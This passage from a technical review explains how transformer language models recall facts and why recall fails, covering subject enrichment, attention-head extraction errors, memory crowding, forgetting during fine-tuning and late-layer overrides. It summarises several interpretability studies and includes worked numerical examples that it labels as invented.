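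The bound can't show whether a real model is full. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights, and at 16 bits each they could hold more than two billion such facts if the model used the weights for nothing else.

All these calculations use random, fixed input vectors. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) instead let training shape the vectors. Each subject's vector became a combination of that subject's attributes, and a small MLP learned to select the attribute that corresponds to the given relation. The required vector width grows with the number of relations but only logarithmically with the number of subjects.

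This was tested on one-layer models with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Memorizing all 65,536 facts took a width of 128 with trained vectors and 512 with fixed random ones. The trained MLP was then frozen, and a new set of invented facts was written into the subject vectors. Without retraining, the MLP produced the correct answer for a substantial share of the new facts, so it couldn't have been storing the original facts itself.

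This approach doesn't save much storage overall, because every subject needs its own vector. A large language model has no single embedding for "Pietro Mennea", so its early layers would have to build the combined vector from the name. If the vector is too narrow, the right attributes may be present but hard to separate. This mostly made the small models confuse relations, which is a failure of extraction rather than enrichment.

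### How training builds and damages the lookup

A model can also lack a fact that it saw in training and had room for. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million weights as it learned invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. Each attribute had 25 sentence patterns. For each person, training used 20 of them and testing used the other 5, so the model couldn't succeed just by repeating a memorized sentence.

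The model first learned how common each attribute value was across the population. Its performance then plateaued at the level achievable by knowing these frequencies but nothing about individuals. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. The model started to learn where each person was born only after the plateau.

During the plateau, the model developed the attention that carries attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. It had learned to join names much earlier, within a few hundred training steps, though the researchers caution that their setup may have encouraged this.

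One experiment tested whether attention was delaying learning. A new model was trained from the start with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, and its own training showed no plateau. The proposed explanation is that a wrong prediction produces a correction signal, which travels back to the name through attention. If the model barely attends to the name when it predicts the attribute, little of the signal reaches the MLP layers that should store the fact.

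Zucchet and colleagues infer that the final model doesn't retain data from before the end of the plateau. A fact that appears only early in training could then be lost even if the model has plenty of room for it. The researchers say they can only speculate about whether large models go through similar plateaus when they learn facts from ordinary text.

The biographies also suggest that a model predicts from the overall frequencies when it has never learned a name, as it did during the plateau. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer model goes through a similar stage, in which it would name a random capital when asked for the capital of France.

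Once the biography model had learned facts about some people, it began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people absent from its training data. The subject vector of an unknown person therefore probably contains some information, possibly the attributes of people with similar names. If so, it would closely resemble the result of failed joining.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned the trained model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people had collapsed, and it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover the old facts but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no such damage, so further training alone wasn't the cause.

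Recall of the old facts may have collapsed because the MLP layers overwrote old key-value pairs while learning new ones for the new people. A small MLP without attention showed the same collapse on a simple association task, which supports this explanation. Learning the new people could also have disrupted the attention patterns, leaving the old facts intact in the MLP layers but inaccessible, but these patterns barely changed.

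The evidence is indirect, because attention patterns show which tokens the heads attend to but not what information they copy from them. Zucchet and colleagues don't report testing whether the subject vectors still contained the old attributes in a weaker form.

In the matrix memory, new facts do some harm to old ones because each new term adds its overlaps to every score. This doesn't explain such a sudden collapse in a model that can eventually learn the new people. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the collapse to overconfident predictions about new people. Training takes many steps to correct these predictions and damages the old facts in the process.

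A drop in scores after fine-tuning isn't enough to diagnose this kind of damage in a larger model. The answer format may have changed, as in the medical experiment by Chen and colleagues, or the facts may have weakened without disappearing.

### Telling the causes apart

The first thing to test is whether the subject vector contains the particular attribute. The share of related words can't show this, because a vector for Canada could be full of Canadian words and still lack "Ottawa". Ravfogel and colleagues used a more specific test on five language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to map the subject vector to the output direction of the correct answer's first token, then tested it on other subjects.

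When the subject was a person, the probe's mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.44 at the input embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer. This measure is 1 if the correct answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The best layers were roughly 50 to 80% of the way through the networks, so a tester who picks too early a layer could mistake unfinished enrichment for failed enrichment. In Pythia, the sport was readable much earlier, but that classifier only had to choose among three sports, while this probe ranks the whole vocabulary.

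The probe also misses many facts. On facts that the models recalled correctly, it ranked the correct answer first in only 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. When a model gives a wrong answer, the probe's failure to find the attribute is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is missing. A fairer test would compare the probe's success rate on questions the model gets right with its rate on questions the model gets wrong, using the same relation and similar subjects.

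If the rate is clearly lower for wrong answers, the next step is to find out what restores the attribute. For each possible cause, the table lists the change that should work if that cause is responsible, along with the closest experiment.

| Cause | What should restore the attribute | Closest experiment | Answers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed joining | The joined vector from a form of the name that works | Google DeepMind removed attention in the first layers | Only facts the model recalled correctly |
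| Fact never stored, or memory too crowded | More training or a larger model | Nichani and colleagues varied model size and number of facts | Correct and wrong answers in small models |
| Damage from later training | MLP weights from before that training | Zucchet and colleagues compared attention before and after fine-tuning | Facts a small model had learned and then lost |

The misspelled magazine name "Korrespodent" would be a simple case for the joining test. A tester would first check that the model gives the right country for "Korrespondent", then save the vector at the last token of the correct name, just after the joining layers, and copy it into the run with the misspelled name. If the answer becomes correct, the fault arose before the lookup. If it stays wrong, the model may be reading the name at another token, or a later step may have failed.

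This test can't help with a rare name that the model doesn't recognize in any form. Putting a passage about the person before the name might produce the right answer, but the attention heads could be drawing information directly from the passage. The tester would have to probe the subject vector with and without the passage to see whether enrichment had improved. The same comparison would work for an ambiguous name, with an identifying phrase in place of the passage.

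A tester could check for damage by replacing the current model's MLP weights with those from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. If this restores the lost attribute and restoring the old attention weights instead does not, the damage was in the MLP layers. Layers that have changed together may not work when only some are restored, so the tester should also check that the mixed model still recalls facts it hadn't lost. Outsiders can run this test only on models whose developers publish checkpoints, as EleutherAI does for Pythia.

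It is harder to tell whether a model lacks a fact because its memory is full or because it had too little training. If teaching it the missing fact makes it forget others, that doesn't prove its memory is full, since the biography model forgot old facts even though it could go on to learn new ones. Comparing model sizes doesn't separate the two causes either. The larger Gemma 3 models have fewer encoding failures, which fits a shortage of room in the smallest one, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a fact. Researchers can train a small model until it stops improving and measure how many facts it holds, but doing the same with a large language model would take far more compute.

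## Attention heads that extract the wrong attribute

A vector that contains "Ottawa" can still lead to the answer "Toronto" if the attention heads bring the wrong attribute to the end of the prompt. In the logit-lens sorting, 33 to 78% of wrong answers were attributed to this step, depending on the model.

According to Geva and colleagues, the relation determines which attribute the heads retrieve. Chughtai and colleagues found a less selective process, in which many heads retrieve attributes other than the one requested and the model outputs the answer with the most support overall.

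### Partial evidence from different heads

"Summing Up the Facts" uses 106 prompts written by hand, covering ten relations, and tests them mainly on Pythia-2.8b. One prompt is "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The paper measures each component's contribution with direct logit attribution, which applies the logit lens to the output of a single head or MLP layer. Apart from a rescaling, these contributions add up to each word's final logit.

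The team also split each head's contribution into a part from the subject tokens and a part from the relation tokens. They call a head a subject head for a given relation if, on average, the subject part of its support for the correct answer is more than ten times the relation part. In a relation head, the relation part is more than ten times the subject part, and a mixed head falls in between. The team admits the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

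Subject heads attend to the subject and extract whatever they specialize in. One head in layer 17 extracts places. For the Colosseum it raises the scores of "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman", and for Michael Jordan it raises those of "USA" and "Chicago". These heads can also extract the wrong attribute. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a sport head raises the score of "basketball".

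Relation heads attend to words like "country" and raise the logits of many countries at once, largely regardless of the subject. Swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects hardly changed performance on average. MLP layers at the last position similarly raise the logits of many answers of the right type without favoring the correct one.

Mixed heads use information from both the subject tokens and the relation tokens. For the Colosseum prompt, one head in layer 23 adds 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject tokens and 0.30 from the relation tokens.

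Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures exclude several components that lower the correct answer's logit.

The relation can also influence a subject head by changing how strongly the head attends to the subject, which is closer to what Geva and colleagues describe. But the team found only a handful of clear cases, all involving countries, so in most cases the unwanted attributes reach the last position too. For the Colosseum, the model correctly ranks "Italy" first, but "Albania" is second and "Rome" third. Only the relation supports "Albania," a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and only the subject supports "Rome," which isn't a country.

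### How the wrong answer can win

Each row below shows how much one source adds to the logits of three candidate answers to "The Colosseum is in the country of". The numbers are invented, but they put the answers in the same order as the real model does.

| Source | Italy | Albania | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.8 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Mixed heads, from the subject tokens | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
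| Mixed heads, from the relation tokens | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| MLP layers | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Total with the relation signal halved | 4.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Total with the subject signal halved | 5.4 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

"Italy" has the highest total, although it doesn't come first in any of the five rows. On its own, the subject side would produce "Rome", because texts about the Colosseum often mention the city, and the relation side would produce "Albania", because relation heads and MLP layers favor some countries over others regardless of the subject.

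Suppose an unusual wording weakens the relation signal, so that the last three sources contribute half as much. "Italy" drops to 4.8 and "Rome" to 5.2, so the model answers "Rome", even though the vector at "Colosseum" contains "Italy" just as strongly as before. If the subject signal is halved instead, the model answers "Albania". Weak enrichment of the subject or weak attention to a well-enriched subject could produce this same wrong answer.

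Ablations suggest that recall can fail if either the subject heads or the relation heads fail. The team removed each group's direct contribution to the logits but left its effect on later layers in place, because later layers often compensate when a component is removed completely. For the prompts about countries, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability) rose from 0.51 to about 1.8 without the subject heads' direct contribution, and to about 4.1 without that of the relation heads. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 60%, 17% and 2%.

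Other relations depend on different sources. For sports, removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17%, while removing the MLP contribution raised it by 483%. For the main nutrient in a food, removing the relation heads raised it by just 11%. The loss doesn't show which word gained the lost probability, so these results don't establish that a model outputs "Rome" when the relation heads fail.

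The correct answer ranked first for most of the prompts, so the explanation of how a weakened signal leads to a wrong answer is inferred from how correct answers arise. The few prompts where the correct answer ranked second to tenth would allow a small first test. If the additive account explains errors, the top-ranked word in those prompts should have unusually strong support from one side, or the correct word should have unusually weak support from the other.

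Information about the subject and the relation is also harder to separate in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, some heads that attended only to the relation tokens still boosted the correct sport, such as basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. Blocking the relation tokens from attending to the subject made one such head go back to boosting the same sports for every player. Information about the player had evidently moved to the relation tokens, where the head read it. A head's attention to the relation tokens is therefore weak evidence of whether it uses information about the relation, the subject or both.

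### Attention to the subject and accuracy

If weak attention to the subject can cause a wrong answer, attention to the subject should be weaker when the model is wrong. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Attention Satisfies* on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They treat a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. In a question about when Kobe Bryant was born, the constraint tokens are his name. A question about a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the period.

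The team compiled ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts. Seven had one constraint per question and covered facts such as players' birth years, film directors and company headquarters. The other three had two constraints per question and asked for books, Nobel laureates born in a particular city, and words with given first and last letters.

For every head in every layer, they recorded how strongly the last position attends to the constraint tokens. They used the highest weight on any token of the constraint, because the last token isn't always the important one. With "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, most of the attention goes to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr.". They then trained a simple classifier called SAT Probe:

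p(correct) = σ(w·A + b)

A is the list of attention weights, which has 1,024 entries for the 7-billion-parameter model. The values of w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The classifier does not use the content of any vector. For questions with two constraints, it estimates a probability for each constraint and multiplies the two probabilities.

Answers were more often correct when attention to the constraints was higher. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 18% of questions about basketball players' birth years. SAT Probe predicted which answers were correct with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the model's own confidence and 0.74 for the player's popularity, measured by the number of site links on the player's Wikidata page. Among the fifth of questions with the highest probe scores, 47% of the answers were wrong, compared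 with 95% among the fifth with the lowest scores.

Across the datasets, SAT Probe performed about as well as confidence or slightly worse, and a classifier using both usually did best. The two measures sometimes differed, as when the model was confident and wrong but its attention to the constraint was close to zero.

Comparisons between model sizes also fit this pattern. When a larger Llama-2 model answered a question about a player correctly and a smaller one did not, the larger model usually attended relatively more to the player's name.

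This evidence does not establish that weak attention causes the errors. If the model has stored little about a player, the vector at his name may poorly match what the head responds to. Attention would then be weak because enrichment had failed, and forcing the head to attend more would not help, since the vector would contain little information about the player.

A player's fame could also explain the correlation. Famous players appear more often in training text, so models recall more facts about them and may also attend more strongly to their names. The team could predict a player's popularity from the attention weights alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. SAT Probe predicted accuracy better than popularity did, but the team measured popularity by site links, which are only a rough measure of how often a name occurs in training text.

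For the two smaller models, attention weights from roughly the first half of the layers predicted errors about as well as weights from all layers on most datasets. Extraction happens mainly in the later layers, so at least some of the signal that predicts errors appears before it, which hints at an earlier cause. The model's difficulty with an unfamiliar name may already affect attention in the first half of the network.

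To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to raise the attention weights on questions the model gets wrong and see whether the answers improve. They would have to use subjects whose vectors are known to contain the attribute, since extra attention can't retrieve an attribute that isn't there. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave steering attention this way to future work.

The measure would also miss some extraction errors. In the invented example, the model answers "Rome" because the signal from the relation is weak, but it still attends to "Colosseum" as strongly as usual. In most of the datasets with one constraint, such as the birth years, the constraint is the subject and the relation never changes, so SAT Probe is unlikely to detect these errors. The team also found errors where the model attended to the constraints, and confusion between relations might explain some of them.

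### The right subject with the wrong relation

To find out how often a model returns a true attribute of the right subject that answers a different question, researchers need to know every fact the model was trained on. Ravfogel and colleagues had this information for their one-layer models, which learned 16 random facts about each of 4,096 subjects. The combined vector that training produces for each subject is roughly a sum:

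s ≈ P₁a₁ + P₂a₂ + … + P₁₆a₁₆

Here a₁ is the subject's attribute for the first relation, and P₁ is a matrix that puts it into the part of the vector reserved for that relation. If the vector is too narrow for 16 separate parts, the parts overlap, and the MLP gets a mixture of attributes when it selects one part.

The team predicted two kinds of error. In a gating failure, the model gives the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation. In crowding, it gives the answer for a subject with a similar vector, or an answer whose own vector is close to the correct answer's. They trained models that were too narrow to hold all the facts and classified every error. As a control, they did the same with models whose subject vectors stayed at their random starting values, which forces the other weights to store the facts.

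| Subject vectors | Width | Accuracy | Gating failures, share of errors | Crowding, share of errors | Median rank of the correct answer in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% | 6.1% | 36 |
| Trained | 32 | 13% | 81% | 5.7% | 13 |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% | 5.3% | 3 |
| Random | 128 | 7% | 10% | 1.6% | 124 |
| Random | 256 | 55% | 39% | 1.6% | 7 |

In the three models with trained vectors, 84–89% of the errors belonged to one of the two families, and nearly all of those were gating failures. If the wrong answers were chosen at random, only 0.37% would be gating failures, because only 15 of the 4,095 possible wrong answers belong to the same subject.

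At a width of 48, the model gave an average of 36% of its probability to the correct attribute and 34% to the subject's other 15 attributes. When it was wrong, the correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. The model had identified the right subject but narrowly failed to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

At similar accuracy, the control models with random vectors made far fewer gating failures, so the confusion between relations comes largely from packing the attributes into one vector. But 39% is still about a hundred times the chance rate, so some confusion also arises in the other kind of memory.

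These percentages don't carry over to large language models. In the experiment, an MLP does the selecting and attention only averages the tokens, so the results aren't direct evidence about attention heads. The models also had to be too narrow for their facts, and nobody has established that large language models are.

The choice of facts probably matters even more. In the experiment, every relation draws its answers from the same pool of 4,096, so an answer to the wrong question is still a possible answer to the right one. In ordinary language, the relation heads and MLP layers favor answers of the right type, which makes "Rome" less likely when the question asks for a country. Gating failures may therefore be more common between relations that share a type of answer, such as the cities where someone was born and worked. The answer "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace fits this pattern.

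The team compares its errors to a language model confusing one capital city with another. In the experiment's terms, giving another country's capital is the right relation for the wrong subject, so it resembles crowding, which made up only about 6% of the errors. Answering "Toronto" for the capital of Canada is a better match for the common kind of error, because it gives Canada's largest city instead of its capital.

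Researchers could test a large model on people with many recorded attributes. For each wrong birthplace the model gives, they would check whether it matches another place in the same person's life. They would also check how often it matches a place in a similar person's life, since famous cities appear in many biographies. If the wrong birthplaces match the same person's life clearly more often, that would suggest that gating failures also occur in large models. Ravfogel and colleagues haven't yet run such a test.

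### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

The prompt itself can add support for a wrong answer. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested models with prompts that made a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for Poland's capital. The model could answer with the memorized city, Warsaw, or copy London from the prompt. Copying isn't always a mistake, since a user may want the model to accept a premise. The team made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with every wrong capital.

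One study used Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, whose training text is public, and counted how often each country and city appears in that text. The models gave the memorized capital more often for countries that appear frequently. They copied a false capital from the prompt less often when it was a well-known city such as Beijing than when it was an obscure one such as Palikir. Larger models relied on memory more, and this shift appeared first for the most frequent countries. GPT-2 models followed a similar pattern.

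The team then looked for heads that favor one answer over the other by measuring how much each head contributes to the difference between the logits of the memorized city and the city in the prompt. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, they picked one in layer 15 that supports the memorized answer (the memory head) and one in layer 19 that supports the copied answer (the in-context head). They scaled each of these two heads by multiplying its value vectors, the information it copies from other tokens, by a number α.

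If later layers didn't react to the change, the effect on the memorized city's lead would be simple to calculate:

new lead = old lead + (α − 1)·h

where h is the head's normal contribution to the lead. Suppose that Warsaw leads London by 2 and the memory head contributes 2.5 of that. Switching the head off, with α = 0, puts London ahead by 0.5. With α = −0.7, London leads by 2.25, because the head now actively pushes against Warsaw.

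The best scaling factor α for the memory head on the tuning examples was −0.7. Applying it to the full dataset raised the share of copied answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of memorized ones from 43% to 4%. (The abstract gives 88% for the copied answers.) The intervention doesn't change the layers the head reads from, so a change in extraction alone can reverse an answer. But a negative α does more than remove the head's normal influence, so the result overstates how much recall usually depends on it.

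Shifting answers toward the memorized ones was much harder. Scaling up the memory head raised their share only from 43% to about 50%. One possible reason is that a head can only amplify what it finds at the subject. If the head contributes just 0.2 for a rarely mentioned country and London leads by 3, then by the formula α would have to exceed 16 to change the answer, and such a large value would probably disrupt the model in other ways. The team similarly suggests that changing attention may not be enough when the facts are in the MLP layers.

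The intervention also raised the number of answers that began with a phrase like "The capital of Poland is" from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the city from the prompt. Many of the answers before the intervention had named neither city and just repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Some of the rise in copied answers may therefore come from the model repeating the prompt's whole sentence rather than from direct competition between the two cities.

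The memory head's weights mostly promote geographical words, such as "Italy" and "Naples" or "Greece" and "Athens". When the team applied the same scaling to CounterFact, whose questions cover many other subjects, both memorized and copied answers became less common and the model gave more answers that matched neither. The head is therefore not a general switch between memory and prompt. In another sample of prompts, a head in layer 11 had a similar effect on capitals, although its weights showed no clear theme. A researcher who recovers a memorized capital by scaling one head can use that head to change answers about capitals, but would need to search again for a question about who developed a computer chip.

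## Correct answers overridden in the late layers

A model can still answer wrongly after its attention heads have brought the right attribute to the end of the prompt. Several layers usually remain between this extraction and the output, and they all add to the same vector. In a 32-layer model, the most probable next word may be "Ottawa" at layer 22 but "Toronto" after layer 32.

A wrong answer is a late override if the first token of the correct answer ranks highest in the whole vocabulary under the logit lens at some intermediate layer, but a wrong token ranks highest after the last layer. Both rankings are taken at the last position of the prompt. It isn't enough for "Ottawa" to rank above "Toronto" at an intermediate layer, because the two could rank 4,000th and 5,000th there.

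### How a lead disappears

The table shows the logits of two words across the layers of a model given the prompt "What is the capital of Canada? It is the city of". All the numbers are invented.

| Source | Added to "Ottawa" | Added to "Toronto" | Running total, "Ottawa" | Running total, "Toronto" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–18 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Layers 19–22 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
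| Layers 23–31 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Attention, layer 32 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| MLP, layer 32 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

"Ottawa" takes the lead during extraction in layers 19 to 22. The next layers reduce its lead from 1.4 to 0.8, and the last MLP layer leaves "Ottawa" 1.0 behind.

The last MLP layer changes the answer here, but weak extraction also contributed to the error. If extraction had added 6.5 to "Ottawa" instead of 4.5, the same MLP output would have left "Ottawa" ahead by 1.0. A late override can therefore start with weak extraction, or with weak enrichment before that.

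A drop in the logit of "Ottawa" isn't enough for an override either. If the last MLP layer had subtracted 1.5 from the logits of both cities, "Ottawa" would still rank above "Toronto". Its probability would drop, though, and it could fall below a third word whose logit the layer had raised, such as "not".

### The same fact in several wordings

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models’ Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked for this pattern in Llama-2 7B chat. They rewrote CounterFact into more than 30,000 prompts, with about four wordings for each relation, and kept facts that the model got right under one wording and wrong under another. In their illustration, the model completes "The capital of Canada is the city of" with "Ottawa", but answers "Toronto" when the prompt is phrased as a question.

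This design is useful because the correct run is evidence that the model stores the fact, and the wrong run then shows how recall failed. The evidence is weaker for relations with few possible answers, such as continents, where one right answer in four could be a guess.

The team sorted about 200 errors by hand and found that roughly half were wrong entities, while the rest were irrelevant or noncommittal answers. For example, when asked for the professional field of the mathematician Isaac Barrow, the model answered that it was "not clear from the provided biographical information". The rival word in that run was "not", and "mathematics" didn't gain much probability in any layer.

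For each pair of runs, the team applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and tracked the first token of the correct answer and, if there was a wrong answer, its first token too.

| Word followed | Ranks first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, successful runs | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct answer, failed runs | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| Wrong answer, failed runs | 68.0% | 92.7% |

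According to the paper, the team calculated these percentages by taking all the failed runs for each relation and finding, at each layer, the share in which the correct word ranked first. They kept the highest share from any layer before the output, then averaged these highest shares over all relations.

Suppose a relation has three failed runs. The correct word leads only at layer 20 in the first, only at layer 22 in the second, and never in the third. It leads in 33% of the runs at each of those two layers, so the relation enters the average as 33%, even though the correct word led at some point in two of the three runs. The published 31% is therefore a minimum for the average share of failed runs in which the correct word led before losing, with each relation weighted equally regardless of how many prompts it has.

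That figure may overstate how often late layers override a correct answer, because a word can rank first with a probability of only 3% if the rest of the probability is spread thinly. When Jiang and colleagues plotted probabilities instead of ranks, the correct word's probability stayed low in the vast majority of failed runs. They conclude that most failures happen because the model never extracts the fact. In a minority of failed runs, the correct word became about as probable around layer 20 as in a successful run, and then its probability fell. They show an example of this but don't report how many such cases there were.

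The output of every attention and MLP layer was projected onto the directions of the correct and wrong words to find what works against the correct one. On successful runs, attention and MLP layers both supported the correct word, mostly around layer 20. On failed runs, some of that support remained, but MLP layers near the end lowered the correct word's score and raised the wrong word's.

An ablation experiment on more than 200 pairs of runs also points to an earlier cause. Zeroing outputs at the subject's tokens had much less effect on failed runs than on successful ones, so the model was apparently making little use of the subject when it failed. In the invented table's terms, the correct answer's lead may already have been too small when the last MLP layer erased it.

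The team also trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the way the output word's probability changes through the layers. When the model answers correctly, this probability usually starts near zero and jumps in the middle-to-late layers. The tuned lens often shows a wrong answer building up from the earliest layers without such a jump. The classifier needs only the word the model produced, not the correct answer. It was right 87.9% of the time for Llama-2 7B chat when it used both lenses, and between 82% and 88% of the time for Llama-2 13B chat, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B.

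These figures are probably somewhat too high. The team shuffled all the curves before setting aside a fifth for testing, so other wordings of a test fact could be in the training data. Replies that begin with "not" may also be easy to spot, because "not" often follows "It is" and a lens could predict it before the model has processed the subject. The classifier detects both late overrides and failed extraction, so its accuracy doesn't help to estimate how common overrides are.

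### Damping in the last layer

Late layers also lower the probability of correct answers when nothing has gone wrong. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) asked GPT-2 small for the capitals of 15 countries, using 15 different wordings. The probability of the correct capital fell sharply in the last of the model's 12 layers.

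They traced the fall to two sources. Most attention heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt and add very common tokens such as "and" or "a", which dilutes the capital's share. The last MLP layer then moves the vector toward an average of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by how often they occur. To isolate this effect, the team fitted the MLP output as

m ≈ b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂a₁₂ + w·r

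where a₁ to a₁₂ are the outputs of the layer's 12 heads, r is the residual stream entering the layer, and the w's are single numbers. The constant vector b is what the MLP adds on every prompt in the set. It pointed almost exactly toward the frequency-weighted average word, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction.

The team then undid both effects. Stopping the heads from attending to earlier tokens raised the final probability of the correct capital from 5.5% to 15.5%, and subtracting b as well raised it to 25.9%.

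Training favors this hedging because the logarithmic loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a model's preferred answer is right 80% of the time. If the model always assigns that answer a probability of 99.9%, its average loss is about 1.38, even if the remaining 0.1% always goes to the correct alternative. If it assigns 80% to the preferred answer and 20% to the alternative, the loss falls to 0.50. Lv and colleagues therefore call the effect an anti-overconfidence mechanism, though they tested the link to word frequency only in the GPT-2 family.

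Damping overrides a correct answer only if another word becomes more probable, most likely one of the common words that the last layer raises. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-2 small tended to continue "The capital of X is" with safe words like "not". Undoing the damping could correct such an error, but it could equally make a model more confident of a wrong capital. Lv and colleagues report the probability of the correct capital but not how many wrong answers became right.

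They also examined Llama-2 7B chat, the model in which Jiang and colleagues found late MLP layers reducing support for the correct answer. The attention heads in its last layer increased support for the correct capital, but the last MLP layer still reduced it. Some of the reduction Jiang and colleagues saw on failed runs is therefore probably normal for this model, though they found it was stronger on those runs than on successful ones.

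Late suppression can be useful too. Two attention heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small mainly lower the score of the country's name, which is still high just before the capital becomes the top prediction. Without such suppression, a model might complete "The capital of France is" with "France".

### Prompts that trigger suppression

Instructions in the prompt can make a model suppress a fact it has recalled. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 chat models to complete factual statements truthfully without using a certain word. For instance, a model had to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" without using "California". On average, forbidding the correct answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding an incorrect one.

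They divided the final vector of the 7-billion-weight model into 1,057 parts (the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers, plus the initial embedding). They took these parts from a run in which the correct answer was forbidden and put them, one after another, into the final sum of a run in which a different word was forbidden. Replacing 35 parts (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) reproduced the full suppression. The number was 36 for the 13-billion-weight model and 34 for the 70-billion-weight model.

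The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word about 20% of their attention on average, compared with less than 1% for the other heads. Otherwise the 35 parts had little in common, and the team couldn't fully work out how even one of the heads finds the forbidden word.

The suppression can also affect a word that isn't forbidden. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model gave the correct answer, "California", a probability of 96.3%. The team then changed the instructions to describe the model as an assistant "from California", and the probability fell to 17.7%, behind the wrong answer "San Francisco". Undoing the change in the most important suppressor head made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%.

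This is a clear causal case of a model losing a fact it can otherwise recall, but it may not strictly be a late override. The most important suppressor head is in layer 18 of 32, so the suppression can start before the correct answer has ever ranked first. Wang and colleagues didn't track which word ranked first at each layer.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt did track it in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), though in a different kind of task. They gave 11 models prompts that began with up to 40 text classification examples whose labels were either correct or consistently wrong. In a toy version, the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", and the model must then label "beet". The main experiments used 14 datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and news.

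The team used the logit lens to read the model's answers at intermediate layers. Up to a certain depth, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt were correct or wrong. After that, it rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, the two curves separated about halfway up, between layers 13 and 14, on nearly all datasets. The team calls the decline "overthinking" because the model would do better if it stopped early.

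| Average accuracy after wrong examples | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| Late attention heads removed | 47.6% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Late MLP layers removed | 38.0% | 42.9% | 44.8% |
| Both removed | 47.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, almost the whole effect comes from late attention heads. They attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and copy them. Removing the five heads that did this most strongly in the toy task closed 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and wrong examples on the 14 real datasets, with little loss when the examples were correct.

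The effect is much smaller in the other two models in the table, and in GPT-NeoX it is within the margin of error. Copying the labels may also be what the user wants, since consistently relabeled examples can define a new task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports that heads of this kind help a model with ciphers and base-8 addition, and warns that removing them could damage such abilities.

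These tasks don't require the model to recall a fact about a subject, so Halawi and colleagues don't show that late heads override stored facts. The wrong examples that Simhi and colleagues put before their questions might work in a similar way, but each gave a different answer, so there was no repeated label for a head to copy into the new answer. Overthinking also appeared after correct examples, though to a lesser extent, so false text in the prompt isn't its only cause.

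### Late layers that correct a wrong lead

Late layers can also correct a wrong leading word. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using 278 pairs of short texts that differ only in something like a negation. An invented example is "The door is open" and "The door is not open", each followed by the same question and the same two possible answers.

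A model may favor one of the two answers whatever the text says. To remove this preference, Deng compares the two texts at every layer:

D(l) = [logit(A) − logit(B)] in one text − [logit(A) − logit(B)] in the other

If a model always favors A by 2 points, those 2 points cancel out. The sign of D after the last layer gives the model's decision, but D can have the opposite sign in the middle layers. Deng calls D's largest swing to the opposite sign the "wrong-dip". The models were right on at least 97% of the pairs, but many of their middle layers favored the wrong answer, and only the late layers corrected it.

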